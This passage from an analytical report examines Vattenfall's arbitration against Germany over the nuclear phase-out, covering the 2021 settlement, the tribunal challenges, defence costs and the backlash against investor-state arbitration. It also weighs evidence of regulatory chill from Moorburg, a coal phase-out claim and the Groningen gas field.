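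It is doubtful that Vattenfall should have received all of that large sum. The rate reflects what a generator could earn from 2019 to 2022. If Vattenfall would have produced the electricity only in those years, it was not missing that income from 2011 onwards. The case for interest is stronger if Vattenfall could have used or sold its allowances soon after 2011, but then the calculation should also have used prices from that time.

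### Did the arbitration raise the price?

In a 2024 question to the Bundestag, the Left group described the 1.4 billion euros as the result of an out-of-court settlement of the arbitration. But in May 2021, when members of parliament asked whether the case had added to Vattenfall's compensation, the environment ministry (BMU) replied that the arbitration had not influenced the amount.

The structure of the payment supports the ministry's account. The quantities and the aim of putting Vattenfall on an equal footing with E.ON both follow from the constitutional court's rulings. Vattenfall received nothing for the extra quantities granted in 2010, for which the court required no payment, even though it had complained to the arbitrators about losing them. If the arbitration had been a large part of the bargain, the payment would probably have included some money for them.

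RWE's payment also seems to suggest that the arbitration did not raise the rate, since RWE had no treaty claim over its German reactors yet got the same 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the court had objected to unequal treatment of the utilities, and the government could hardly offer RWE a lower rate for the same kind of loss. If the arbitration did push up Vattenfall's rate, RWE would have benefited as well.

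Such an effect was possible. The court had given no figure, and the ministry acknowledged that the government and the companies disagreed about the method. The government was choosing a number from a wide range while a tribunal considered a claim of several billion euros. By then Germany had also spent more than 20 million euros on its defence.

The contract also required Vattenfall to ask the tribunal to discontinue the arbitration before it could be paid, and a single clause covers both the arbitration and the German lawsuits. Germany and the companies recorded that they disagreed about whether EU law allowed such arbitrations. The agreement was therefore worth more to Germany than settling a constitutional debt alone, and the compensation may partly reflect that.

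The timing does not show whether the constitutional court or the arbitration led to the deal, because the government faced pressure from both at once. The court published its second ruling on 12 November 2020, and the arbitrators began their hearing on damages nine days later. The government announced the deal on 5 March 2021, about a month before the final written arguments on damages were due. In 2018 it had expected to pay less than a billion euros for unused electricity, but the deal raised this to almost 2.3 billion. The 2020 ruling alone can explain much of that increase, since it ruled out the scheme under which Vattenfall had to sell to E.ON first.

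If Vattenfall would have received only the 27.83 euros per megawatt-hour it had accepted from PreussenElektra in 2019 without the arbitration, then the arbitration would have added about 261 million euros. That is the difference of 5.39 euros multiplied by the 48,356 GWh for which Vattenfall received 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour. Starting from Irrek's 15.59 euros instead gives about 850 million euros, though his figure is probably too low. The arbitration may well have added nothing. It more likely made Germany keener to settle everything at once than produced most of the 1.425 billion euros, because Vattenfall could have gone back to the constitutional court for compensation anyway.

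## Why did the case turn many people against investor-state arbitration?

The arbitration lasted nine years and never established whether Germany had broken the Energy Charter Treaty, but it did a lot to make investor-state arbitration unpopular in Germany. A foreign company was claiming billions of euros because the Bundestag had passed a law with broad support. From 2013 the EU was also negotiating a trade agreement with the United States that might have given American investors a similar right to sue. Some of the criticism was fair, but some critics misunderstood what the arbitrators could do.

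### Nine years of procedure

In ICSID's closing order, the arbitrators called the length of the case "extraordinary" and blamed this on its complexity and on how the two sides had conducted it. They had issued 47 procedural orders, the last on 4 March 2021, the day before the German government announced the settlement.

The case was complex, and the hearing in October 2016 covered jurisdiction, the merits and damages together. The two sides relied on about twenty experts in total, and Germany sent 16 officials from five ministries, the chancellery and the electricity network regulator.

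But many of the orders settled minor disputes. In 2016 Vattenfall asked for documents about an interview with Chancellor Angela Merkel. Germany handed over the transcript on the tribunal's instructions but objected to Vattenfall using it as evidence, so the tribunal had to rule again. After the constitutional court's judgment that December, the two sides could not agree on an English translation, so each filed its own. Vattenfall tried to have Germany's excluded because the translator was not properly certified, but the tribunal refused.

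A decision seemed close in December 2017, when the tribunal said it was drafting one and expected to finish by the end of March. The *Achmea* judgment then came out, and dealing with it took most of 2018. In October 2018 the tribunal sent the parties its eight questions instead of a ruling. The parties worked on the eighth, on damages, for more than two years, until after the video hearing of November 2020.

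Germany caused much of the later delay. In April 2019 the tribunal suggested deciding first whether Germany was liable, and turning to damages only if it was. Vattenfall agreed, but Germany "strongly" objected, and the tribunal dropped the idea. Without that objection, the tribunal might have ruled on the merits well before the settlement. Germany also repeatedly asked for more time. Vattenfall wanted a faster timetable, but it too requested extensions, and it twice failed to have parts of Germany's filings struck out.

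### Two attempts to remove the whole tribunal

Germany had been suspicious of arbitrators from the start. It began questioning Daniel Price, Vattenfall's first choice, three days after the tribunal was complete, and he resigned within a month. Germany asked ICSID to remove all three arbitrators in November 2018 and again in April 2020.

Article 57 of the ICSID Convention makes it hard to disqualify an arbitrator. The challenging party must point to facts that show a "manifest lack" of the qualities an arbitrator needs, which include independent judgment. Those facts must make the arbitrator appear biased to a reasonable outsider, though the party does not have to prove actual bias. When a challenge concerns most of a tribunal, the president of the World Bank decides it. Germany did not want ICSID's staff involved, so ICSID asked for advice from Hugo Siblesz, the head of the Permanent Court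 of Arbitration in The Hague, a separate organisation that administers disputes involving states.

The first challenge was about the eight questions. Seven of them concerned the right of Vattenfall's German subsidiaries to claim. The eighth asked what the damages would be if the tribunal valued the reactors on 29 June 2011, the day before the Bundestag voted, and not on Vattenfall's date of 14 March. Germany made two accusations, which Siblesz (2019), in *Recommendation Pursuant to the Request by ICSID Dated 24 January 2019*, set out and rejected:

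- **The tribunal was helping Vattenfall repair its case.** Germany argued that if Vattenfall's valuation date was wrong, the tribunal had to dismiss the claim and could not invite a new figure. Siblesz replied that the questions had gone to both sides and that arbitrators routinely test their own analysis on the parties. The tribunal had not decided anything yet, and if it later exceeded its powers, Germany could ask for the award to be annulled.
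- **The tribunal treated the two sides unequally.** Between December 2017 and May 2018 it had refused three German requests to file new documents, on the ground that it was too late. A few months later it invited new evidence itself. Siblesz saw no bias in this, because the tribunal had given reasons for its refusals and was now asking for material it thought it needed.

Siblesz was probably right that none of this showed bias, though Germany had some reason to be annoyed. It had heard for months that the deadline for evidence had passed, and then, two years after the hearing, the tribunal reopened one of the largest issues in the case. ICSID rejected the challenge on 6 March 2019, in a short letter that adopted the recommendation.

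Germany's second challenge had five grounds, as Siblesz (2020), in *Recommendation Pursuant to the Request by ICSID Dated 8 May 2020*, explains:

- **An undisclosed opinion.** In 2014 Charles Brower, the arbitrator who had replaced Price, wrote a partly dissenting opinion in another ECT case, *The PV Investors v. Spain*. It dealt with the same clause on locally incorporated companies that mattered in Vattenfall's case. Siblesz found that the Spanish case had raised a different question about the clause, so Brower had not prejudged anything.
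- **"Illicit deliberations."** Germany suspected that the three arbitrators had been discussing Brower's opinion among themselves for years. Siblesz called this entirely speculative, and added that arbitrators may discuss legal ideas that the parties have not raised.
- **The video hearing.** Germany said that the dispute was too complicated for video, and that it would be hard to stop anyone from coaching witnesses off camera. Siblesz held that the format was for the tribunal to decide, and that even a wrong decision would not be evidence of bias.
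- **The timetable.** The tribunal had refused to postpone deadlines in the first weeks of the pandemic, when Germany's damages expert was under a stay-at-home order in Texas and her team could not reach its files. Siblesz again left the balance between speed and thoroughness to the tribunal.
- **Brower's reply to the challenge.** Germany thought that he had argued like an advocate. Siblesz accepted that an arbitrator's reply can reveal hostility, but found that this one kept to the points Germany had raised.

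Malpass, then president of the World Bank, rejected the second challenge on 8 July 2020. The two challenges had stopped the proceedings for more than six months in total.

The complaint about the video hearing was weak. Shiralkar points out that ICSID was running a webinar on how to hold hearings online, and that a similar Spanish challenge failed later that year. The complaint about Brower's opinion deserves more sympathy, although Siblesz's answer to it is convincing. Germany only learned of the opinion in March 2020, more than five years after Brower wrote it, because the award in the Spanish case had not been public. A government cannot easily check an arbitrator's independence without knowing how they have decided other cases.

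The relationship between the two sides also got worse. In September 2019 the tribunal noted that their letters contained "very serious accusations of conspiracy, manipulation of the arbitration proceedings" and bad faith, and told them to substantiate these accusations if they meant to maintain them. Germany then filed a submission accusing Vattenfall, its lawyers and several of its experts of bad faith, and Vattenfall answered in February 2020. The closing order does not record any ruling on these accusations. In an order of May 2018, the tribunal had looked at the statements that Germany called false and concluded that Vattenfall had merely read the evidence differently.

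### What the defence cost

Germany had spent 25.5 million euros defending itself by 29 April 2021, according to the federal environment ministry's report to the Bundestag's environment committee.

| Type of cost | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, including expenses | 10.75 |
| Forensic accountants | 8.82 |
| Government staff working on the case | 2.52 |
| Expert witnesses | 1.85 |
| Fees for the tribunal and ICSID | 1.12 |
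| Copying, translation and other costs | 0.35 |
| Data management | 0.10 |
| Total | 25.51 |

The accountants cost almost as much as the lawyers, which shows how much of the work went into valuing permanently closed reactors. Spending peaked in the two years with major hearings, at about 6 million euros in 2016 and 5.7 million in 2020.

Germany could not recover the 25.5 million euros it spent on the case, because under the settlement each side paid its own costs and they split the tribunal's. But the sum was only about half a per cent of what Vattenfall claimed, so it was worth spending if it improved Germany's chances even slightly.

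### A remedy that E.ON and RWE did not have

The easiest objection to understand was that the system was unfair to other companies. The 13th Amendment had also hurt E.ON and RWE, but only Vattenfall could take its claim to arbitration in Washington. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann described the treaty as giving foreign investors a right to "bypass the domestic courts".

That describes the treaty correctly but not what Vattenfall did, because the company also went to the German constitutional court. Critics could reasonably reply that this was worse, because it gave one company two chances to recover the same loss. But Vattenfall was not paid twice, because the settlement ended both proceedings.

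Defenders of investor-state arbitration say it gives foreigners a neutral forum. A foreign company has no vote in the country where it invests, and the local courts may favour their own government. Arbitration also protects German companies abroad, and RWE and Uniper relied on it against the Netherlands. Vattenfall started at a disadvantage in the German constitutional court, which admitted its complaint only as an exception.

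Defenders can also point out that the constitutional court confirmed Vattenfall had a real grievance. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the company simply wanted to take money from taxpayers.

The case is a weak argument for investor-state arbitration, because it is hard to see why Vattenfall needed a neutral forum outside the German courts. German judges ruled against their own government over the phase-out in 2016 and 2020, and over the fuel tax in 2017, and the beneficiaries included Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. The constitutional court was also faster, giving its main judgment within five years of the complaints, while the arbitrators had not ruled on the merits after nine.

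The best reply is that a treaty has to apply to all its members. The ECT also covered countries whose courts investors trusted much less, and few governments would sign a treaty that singled out their judges as unreliable. That justifies arbitration as part of a bargain with those countries, but it gives Germany little reason to accept such claims from investors in Sweden.

E.ON co-owned the reactors and might also have benefited from the arbitration, which further complicated the complaint about unequal treatment. According to Siblesz, Germany said in 2018 that Vattenfall was claiming 1.8 billion euros "for the economic benefit" of E.ON companies. That would be well over a third of the total.

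Germany argued that the treaty let the German partnerships running the reactors take part in the case but gave them no rights of their own, so Vattenfall could recover only its own share. Shiralkar thinks the wording could support this reading but finds it absurd that a company could be a claimant without being a protected investor. In *Eskosol v. Italy*, another case under the same treaty, the tribunal considered the rights of a similar local company. The Vattenfall tribunal had to decide the same point but never did, so it remains unclear whether a domestic co-owner can profit from its foreign partner's claim.

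### Three arbitrators and an act of parliament

Many critics objected to three private lawyers, one of them chosen by the company, judging a law that parliament had passed. Part of the reply is that the arbitrators could not strike the law down, that Germany had chosen one of them and agreed to the tribunal's president, and that its parliament had approved the treaty in the 1990s.

That reply is sound but omits how arbitrators earn their living. The two houses of the German parliament elect the judges of the constitutional court, who serve a single twelve-year term and have no clients. Arbitrators are paid case by case and depend on companies, governments and their lawyers for the next appointment. Many belong to law firms whose other work may overlap with the dispute they are deciding.

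In January 2018, Germany discovered that Bernard Hanotiau, a law partner of the tribunal's president, Albert Jan van den Berg, had been an arbitrator in a commercial case about the nuclear fuel tax in which E.ON companies were parties. Van den Berg answered that he had known nothing about the case until Germany wrote to him. The two partners kept their work confidential from each other, and the firm's conflict-checking system listed only the formal parties to each dispute. E.ON was not a formal party to Vattenfall's case, so the system could not detect the connection.

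Vattenfall said the other case was about a supply agreement and raised different issues. Germany did not try to remove van den Berg at the time, because a new president would have meant a new hearing and, in its words, "a second bite at the cherry" for Vattenfall. Germany saved the point as a reason to annul an unfavourable award. When Germany raised it again in its first challenge to the tribunal, Siblesz said it was too late for the point to serve as a separate ground.

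There is no evidence that the connection influenced van den Berg. But the episode supports the critics more than Germany's failed challenges do, because his firm's check for conflicts could not have found one involving the company that owned half of Krümmel.

### How secret was it?

For the first four years, the public had almost no information about the case. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Brauch noted in 2014 that the ICSID rules did not prevent the parties from publishing their submissions and the tribunal's decisions. IISD's *A Sliver of Light in a Controversial Nuclear Power Arbitration* adds that both Vattenfall and Germany chose secrecy, even though Germany supported more openness in such cases at the European level.

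The tribunal issued confidentiality orders to protect sensitive documents from both sides, Vattenfall's in 2014 and the German government's in 2015. The first order required the environment ministry of Schleswig-Holstein to certify within five months of the end of the case that it had destroyed, deleted or returned the confidential papers. Germany needed three attempts to get the ministry an exception.

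In August 2016 the arbitrators asked the two sides to agree to some form of public broadcast, and both did. Anyone could watch the October hearing online with a short delay, except for the confidential parts. Vattenfall at first insisted that the recordings not stay available afterwards, but later agreed to leave the first and last days on ICSID's website. ICSID also put the 2020 hearing online, though the tribunal ordered it to take the recordings down 120 days after the case ended.

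The broadcasts made the nuclear case unusually open for an investment arbitration at the time. Dispute Resolution Germany, a law blog, contrasted it with Vattenfall's 2009 case over environmental restrictions on a coal plant in Hamburg, a case critics often cited as an example of secrecy. The claim that a secret court was hearing the nuclear case was therefore largely true until 2016 but misleading afterwards. The broadcasts did not fully answer the criticism, because viewers could hear lawyers refer to witness statements, expert reports and legal briefs but could not read them.

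The press also sometimes confused different kinds of arbitration. Dispute Resolution Germany's *Transparency in Investment Arbitration* credits the Vattenfall case with bringing the subject into the mainstream business press, and describes an article in the weekly *Wirtschaftswoche* about "back room justice". The article's example was Toll Collect, a multi-billion dispute between the German government and a group of companies that included Daimler and Deutsche Telekom. That dispute arose from a contract, not an investment treaty. German companies and the German state used closed hearings too, so these were not a privilege reserved for foreign investors.

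### One government's company against another government

The Swedish state owned Vattenfall, so any award would have come from German taxpayers and benefited Swedish ones. To many people this looked like one EU government using a company to sue another, even though the two governments met regularly in Brussels and could have discussed the dispute there.

Vattenfall could sue even though the Swedish state owns it, because a state-owned company that behaves like a business counts as an investor. Allowing such claims also serves one purpose of investor-state arbitration, which is to keep commercial disputes out of diplomacy. If Vattenfall had not been able to sue, it might have asked the Swedish government to press its case, and a disagreement about the value of two reactors could have become a dispute between Sweden and Germany.

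That is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but state ownership weakens the usual argument for investor protection. That argument is typically made for a private company with no influence over the host government. Sweden, which owns Vattenfall, votes on EU energy law alongside Germany and has many other ways to make its views known. But Vattenfall competed with E.ON and RWE in the same market and lost its reactors under the same law. If Germany had been free to compensate those private competitors but not Vattenfall, state ownership would have become a reason to treat the company worse.

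### The case in the fight over TTIP and CETA

Negotiations on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a planned agreement between the EU and the United States, began in July 2013. The EU was also finishing a similar agreement with Canada, the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA). Both were going to include investor-state arbitration, and opponents in Germany could now cite a case against their own country. They argued that if a Swedish company could demand billions over the nuclear phase-out, thousands of American companies could do the same over any law they disliked.

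As a comparison this was fair, because an American owner of a German reactor would probably have brought much the same claim if a treaty had allowed it. But the campaign also left people with some wrong ideas about the case:

- **Vattenfall was not trying to stop the phase-out.** It only wanted compensation.
- **Rejecting TTIP or CETA would not have affected the claim.** Vattenfall sued under the ECT, and neither of the new agreements covered a Swedish company's investments in Germany.
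- **The arbitrators did not order Germany to pay 1.425 billion euros.** Germany agreed to pay it in the settlement.

The European Commission paused the negotiations on investor protection in 2014 and asked the public for its views. It received nearly 150,000 replies, most of them hostile. About 97 per cent came through campaign groups' websites with prepared answers, so they are better evidence of how well opponents had organised than of public opinion in general. Only about a fifth of the replies came from Germany. Campaigners elsewhere relied at least as much on the tobacco company Philip Morris's claims against Australia and Uruguay over cigarette packaging as on the Vattenfall case. Vattenfall therefore cannot explain the whole backlash, but it helps to explain why opposition was so strong in Germany.

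The German government was in an awkward position because German companies were still using investment treaties abroad. In 2014 the economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, argued that countries with well-developed legal systems did not need investor-state arbitration between them. In October 2015 at least 150,000 people marched against TTIP and CETA in Berlin.

In October 2016, while the tribunal was hearing Vattenfall's case in Washington, the German constitutional court refused to stop the government from approving CETA but set conditions, which meant, among other things, that the investment chapter would have to wait for national ratification. A day later, the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, voted against the agreement and delayed its signing until the end of the month. The TTIP talks stopped after the American election that November, and in 2019 the EU's governments declared their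 negotiating mandate obsolete.

### The investment court

The Commission had tried to preserve investor protection by changing who decides the cases. In September 2015 it proposed a permanent investment court to replace arbitrators chosen by the parties, and in early 2016 the EU and Canada revised CETA to include one.

Under CETA, the EU and Canada jointly appoint a fifteen-member tribunal, with five members from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries. Three members hear each case, assigned by rotation so that an investor cannot choose its judge. Members may not work as lawyers or paid experts in other investment disputes. A separate appeal tribunal can correct errors of law and obvious errors of fact. Hearings are open, and most documents are public.

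These rules address many of the objections to how Vattenfall's case was run. Under them, neither side could have picked an arbitrator, and the public could have read the briefs. Vattenfall would also have had to choose between arbitration and the German courts, since CETA requires an investor to drop any national court proceedings over the same measure before bringing a claim.

Opponents of investor-state arbitration won better judges and more openness, but the court still gives only foreign investors the right to sue, which critics disliked most. It is also open to state-owned companies. An investor can still claim on behalf of a local company it controls, and the damages go to that company, so the question of what a domestic co-owner like E.ON should gain could come up again.

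More than ten years after the Commission's proposal, the investment court has not heard a case. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that CETA's version was compatible with EU law. The result differed from *Achmea* partly because CETA forbids the tribunal to give binding interpretations of EU law. Most of CETA has applied since September 2017, but the investment court cannot start until every EU member state has ratified the agreement. The parliament of Cyprus rejected it in 2020, the Bundestag voted for ratification in December 2022, and the French Senate voted against it in 2024. In 2025 ten member states had still not ratified.

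The EU has agreed to set up similar courts with Singapore, Vietnam and Chile, and these courts also depend on national ratification. Since 2017, governments at UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, have been discussing a single worldwide court. They have produced a code of conduct for arbitrators and a plan for a centre to advise poorer countries, but the court is much more contentious.

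The old system still operates wherever treaties provide for it. Germany did more to limit its exposure to claims like Vattenfall's by leaving the Energy Charter Treaty than by supporting the new court.

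## Do investors' claims stop governments from closing what they think dangerous?

Vattenfall's nuclear claim did not reopen its reactors or delay the closure of any others. But an ECT claim the company had brought against Germany three years earlier, over a coal-fired power plant in Hamburg, ended with the city loosening the plant's environmental conditions. So such claims can change what governments do. It is much harder to say how often this happens, or why it happened in only one of Vattenfall's two cases.

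### What counts as regulatory chill

Critics of investment treaties call this effect regulatory chill, meaning that a government delays, weakens or drops a measure because it fears an investor's claim. It can happen at several stages:

- Officials abandon an idea before anyone outside the ministry hears of it.
- The government announces a measure but waits, for instance until a tribunal has decided a similar case elsewhere.
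- It adopts a weaker version, or makes an exception for the investor.
- It adopts the whole measure but pays the owner more than domestic law requires, to avoid being sued.

The last of these is regulatory chill only in a loose sense, since the measure stays in place. But a government that has overpaid for one closure may be slower to order another.

The definition of regulatory chill covers bad measures as well as good ones. If a government drops a rule designed to ruin a foreign competitor, that also counts as chill, and the treaty has worked as its drafters intended.

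To show that regulatory chill has occurred, a researcher has to know what the government would have done without the threat of a claim. That is difficult even when parliament weakened a law in public, because ministers usually had other reasons too, and it is close to impossible when a proposal never left a ministry. Researchers have therefore relied largely on case studies, but they tend to choose cases where chill seems to have occurred, so we can learn little from them about how common it is.

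Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders for IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, mainly in the Canadian province of Ontario and mostly current or former officials in environment and trade ministries. They reported that ministries had changed how they vet new proposals to account for trade rules and investor claims. This shows that officials consider the risk, but if a ministry checks a proposal and then goes ahead, the only effect is a delay. Van Harten and Scott also point out that governments are unlikely to publicise changes they made to appease a foreign investor, because they want to protect their reputation.

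### The coal plant at Moorburg

Vattenfall announced in 2004 that it would build a large coal-fired plant at Moorburg, on the Elbe in Hamburg. The 2.6 billion euro project was unpopular, and in October 2007 about 12,000 people signed a petition against it. The city nevertheless made a provisional contract with Vattenfall that year, with some limits on the plant's effect on the river. Its terms depended on the final permit. In November the city allowed construction to begin.

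Romano (2009), in *Vattenfall v. Germany*, notes that Vattenfall had received its first permission under an earlier Hamburg government. In 2008 the Greens, who had campaigned against the plant, joined a new city government. On 30 September that year the city issued the water permit with additional restrictions on how much river water the plant could use, how warm the returned water could be, and how much oxygen the river had to contain.

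Vattenfall said these conditions went beyond the 2007 contract and would make the plant uneconomical. Hamburg answered that the EU's Water Framework Directive required them. The directive obliged member states to bring their rivers up to a certain quality by 2015, and the city said it was asking the same of all industry along the Elbe. Vattenfall challenged the permit in Hamburg's higher administrative court and, in the spring of 2009, also filed a claim with ICSID. It wanted about 1.4 billion euros, according to IISD's *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration*.

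Hamburg had issued the permit, but the claim was against the federal government because the treaty makes a state responsible for what its cities and regions do. The federal government would therefore have had to pay any compensation.

The tribunal never ruled on the claim. In March 2010 the two sides suspended the case to negotiate, and on 25 August they signed an agreement, which the arbitrators later copied into ICSID's *Award* (2011). It made the end of the arbitration depend on several conditions, most of which Hamburg had to fulfil:

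1. Vattenfall and the city would settle the lawsuit in the Hamburg court.
2. The city would issue a modified water permit that took effect immediately.
3. It would release Vattenfall from two promises in the 2007 contract, to build a cooler for the water flowing back into the river and to lay pipelines for district heating.
4. It would issue certain further permits. Vattenfall's board described these as permits for a cooling tower.

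If the city had not done all this by 31 March 2011, either side could have resumed the arbitration. Hamburg met the deadline, and the tribunal issued its award on 11 March 2011, the day the tsunami struck Fukushima. The agreement contains no admission of fault and provides for no payment to Vattenfall. It refers to the separate settlement with the city, which is not attached.

The plant started up in February 2014. According to *Vattenfall vs. Germany I*, a page by campaigners against such claims, the EU's highest court ruled in April 2017 that Germany had broken EU environmental law by authorising the plant without making sure that its water use would not harm protected fish. Hamburg had counted on a new fish ladder upstream to make up for the fish that the plant's cooling system killed, but nobody had yet shown that the ladder would work.

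The court objected to how Hamburg had assessed the plant before approving it in 2008, when the stricter conditions still applied, so the ruling does not prove that the arbitration forced Germany to break EU law. But it does make it hard to argue that the stricter conditions were excessive.

Moorburg is a good example of a government weakening a measure while an investor's claim was pending. The agreement made the new permit a condition for ending the case. Bernasconi (2009), who wrote the IISD paper for Greenpeace Germany, had warned during the talks that they might have this result. The agreement doesn't show how much the arbitration contributed. Vattenfall also had a German lawsuit and a contract with the city, and might have won a looser permit with those alone. The arbitration probably helped, since it gave the federal government a reason to want the city to compromise, which a purely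 local lawsuit would not have done.

### Why the nuclear closure went ahead

Four months after the Moorburg award, parliament closed Brunsbüttel and Krümmel immediately and without compensation. The federal government had just spent two years defending an ECT claim by the reactors' owner, Vattenfall, so it can hardly have overlooked the risk of another.

Differences between the two measures help to explain this. Moorburg's permit concerned one plant, and officials could adjust a temperature limit or stop requiring a cooler without changing any law. The phase-out was an act of parliament that covered every German reactor. An exception for Vattenfall would have required a new vote, and E.ON and RWE would have demanded the same. The government was also under heavy public pressure after Fukushima, so giving way to a foreign company would have been politically damaging.

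Germany could also afford the sum. Vattenfall claimed 4.7 billion euros, about 1.5 per cent of federal spending in 2012, and the state could expect to pay it once, if at all.

After Vattenfall filed its claim, Germany could have softened the phase-out law to end the case, but the amendments of 2018 and 2021 dealt only with compensation, and both reactors stayed shut. Vattenfall wanted only money, which left little room for a deal on the closure itself.

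### What researchers have measured

Several recent studies look at many cases together. *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty* (Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen, 2023) found that governments had abandoned nearly 24 per cent of the regulations that private investors had challenged, so about three quarters survived. The abandoned share is substantial, but there is no obvious benchmark for it, since governments also repeal rules that nobody has challenged, and investors presumably prefer to challenge the rules with the weakest legal basis.

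In a working version of the study, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2021) argue that a government is more likely to change a rule if the company can disrupt the country's place in global value chains, the networks of firms in different countries that make parts of the same product. If so, some of what looks like the effect of treaties comes from the company's economic weight, because a manufacturer that could move its factories abroad can put pressure on the government even without an arbitration clause.

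Carolina Moehlecke has also studied the tobacco disputes, in which Philip Morris challenged packaging rules in Uruguay and Australia. Poliscidata's summary, *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, reports that the disputes significantly delayed two specific anti-smoking regulations, but that their overall effect was much more limited than people had assumed. This suggests that governments reacted to the disputes themselves but kept regulating tobacco in other ways. A general loss of interest in tobacco control would probably have delayed other rules too.

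New Zealand is the clearest individual example of a government delaying a law because of an investor's claim. *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar, 2026) reports that New Zealand held back its law on plain cigarette packaging for years to see how Philip Morris's case against Australia turned out, although the company had not sued New Zealand. Researchers usually have to infer a government's motive, but here the government announced it. The tribunal dismissed the claim against Australia in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its law in 2016. *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) warns that fossil fuel companies could use claims in the same way to slow climate policy.

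Mehranvar's other examples are less certain. Campaign groups reported that France softened a 2017 law against fossil fuel extraction after an oil company threatened to sue. Mehranvar also says that Guatemala, Indonesia, Ghana and Costa Rica weakened or reversed environmental rules after explicit threats. Mehranvar wants to abolish investor-state arbitration and chose examples that support abolishing it, so they show that chill happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

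Maffett, Milone and Rao (2025), in *The Impact of Foreign Investors' Challenges to Domestic Regulations*, use share prices to avoid relying on what governments admit. They find that when a foreign investor challenges a regulation that applies to a whole industry, the shares of companies in that industry rise significantly. It seems more likely that shareholders expect the government to regulate the industry less strictly than that they hope for compensation, because the shares of domestic companies, which cannot readily bring treaty claims, also rise.

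This is probably the best general evidence for chill, because it covers many disputes and doesn't depend on anyone's account of their motives. An important weakness is that share prices measure what investors expect governments to do, and investors can be wrong. A rise in prices also doesn't show whether the expected regulation would have been worthwhile.

These studies suggest that investors' claims have some effect on regulation, but not that governments generally give up once an investor sues. None of them deals specifically with closures on safety grounds, where ministers risk being blamed for an accident if they wait.

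### The claim against Germany's coal phase-out

Two more recent disputes concern closures. In one, the Swiss utility Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET) brought a claim over Germany's 2020 law to end the use of coal for electricity. The law requires the Lünen plant, in which AET has a minority stake, to close by 2031. The plant is relatively new and efficient, and according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025), this put it at a disadvantage under the law.

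In its statement of claim, filed with ICSID in July 2024, AET seeks full compensation and interest at four percentage points above a benchmark rate, much as Vattenfall did. Germany filed its final written defence on 18 May 2026. Judging by the defence's table of contents, in Transnational Dispute Management's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026), Germany's main arguments are that AET did not examine German law before investing, that Swiss law obliged it to leave the Lünen plant anyway, and that for years it either made too little effort to sell its shares or considered them worthless.

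Those arguments concern AET's loss more than Germany's right to give up coal. The tribunal also seems to want to keep the case narrow. It refused to let a group of climate policy experts take part, calling their request unnecessary and late, as Mealey's *Climate Experts Denied Leave To Participate In German Coal Phase-Out Arbitration* (2026) reports. The tribunal had not issued an award by the time Germany filed its defence.

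Alliance Sud, a Swiss group that opposes the claim, fears that a win for AET would encourage other companies to undermine coal phase-outs. That is possible, particularly in countries that have not yet passed such laws. There is no sign so far that the claim has deterred the German government. The law was already three years old when AET sued, and the closing date for Lünen still stands.

### Groningen

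Officials' thinking is much better documented in the case of the Groningen gas field, in the north of the Netherlands, because a parliamentary inquiry questioned them. The field's operator, NAM, is a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil. IISD's *Aftershock in Groningen* (2026), by a researcher at SOMO, a Dutch group critical of the companies, reports that gas extraction had set off more than 1,600 earthquakes and damaged thousands of homes. After the strongest quake, in 2012, the government gradually reduced production. In 2018 it agreed with the companies to stop by 2030, and in 2019 it decided to stop sooner. Parliament made the closure permanent in 2024. An estimated 450 billion cubic metres of gas stayed in the ground, according to Euronews (2024).

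Senior officials told the inquiry that they had feared arbitration from the beginning. Their lawyers warned that once the state restricted production, the companies could plausibly demand a new division of costs and profits, and the companies sometimes threatened to do so. To avoid this, the government renegotiated, and under the 2018 agreement the companies gave up their claims to the remaining gas in return for a larger share of the revenue.

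That looks like the more expensive form of regulatory chill, in which the state pays to be allowed to act. Fear of arbitration may also have contributed to the six-year delay between the quake and the agreement. But the state had a strong financial motive to keep pumping. From 1963 to 2022 it earned 364 billion euros from the field, while the companies earned 65 billion. The inquiry blamed a preference for revenue and secure energy supplies over residents' safety, so fear of arbitration was at most one of several reasons for the delay.

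The officials were also worried about an arbitration clause in the state's 1963 contract with the companies, not an investment treaty. A government can create this risk by signing a contract, and leaving the ECT does not remove it. The 2018 agreement also contained an arbitration clause, and the companies soon used it. They are demanding compensation in the Netherlands for profits they say they lost when the government brought the closure forward. In earlier talks they had asked for up to 3 billion euros, including 1.8 billion for lost revenue, and the government had offered about 300 million. IISD does not expect a final decision before 2028.

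ExxonMobil's treaty claim is a separate case, though news reports have often confused the two. The tribunal's account in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2026) shows that the company is contesting the bills for earthquake damage, although IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure* describes the claim as one for compensation over the faster closure. The Dutch state compensates residents and strengthens their houses, then charges NAM for the cost. NAM has paid 3.96 billion euros under protest. ExxonMobil says the state was too generous at NAM's expense, for example by assuming that gas extraction had caused damage when this was unlikely.

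The company filed this claim through a Belgian subsidiary in September 2024, so it is an intra-EU claim, and the Netherlands disputes its validity. In December 2025 the tribunal refused to stop the Netherlands from issuing further gas tremor levies, as Mealey's *Tribunal Won't Order Netherlands To Cease Issuing Gas Tremor Levies* (2026) reports. But it ordered the Netherlands to suspend a lawsuit in Belgium against the arbitration, according to IISD. In February 2026 the tribunal decided to rule on liability before damages. It has not yet ruled on whether it has jurisdiction. Shell filed its own treaty claim on 23 December 2025.

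The companies have also had some success in ordinary courts. In June 2026 a court in Groningen ruled that NAM did not, for the time being, have to contribute to the state's compensation for the lost value of unsold homes, and ordered a new decision, according to NL Times' *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company* (2026). ExxonMobil complains about this contribution, among other things, in its treaty claim.

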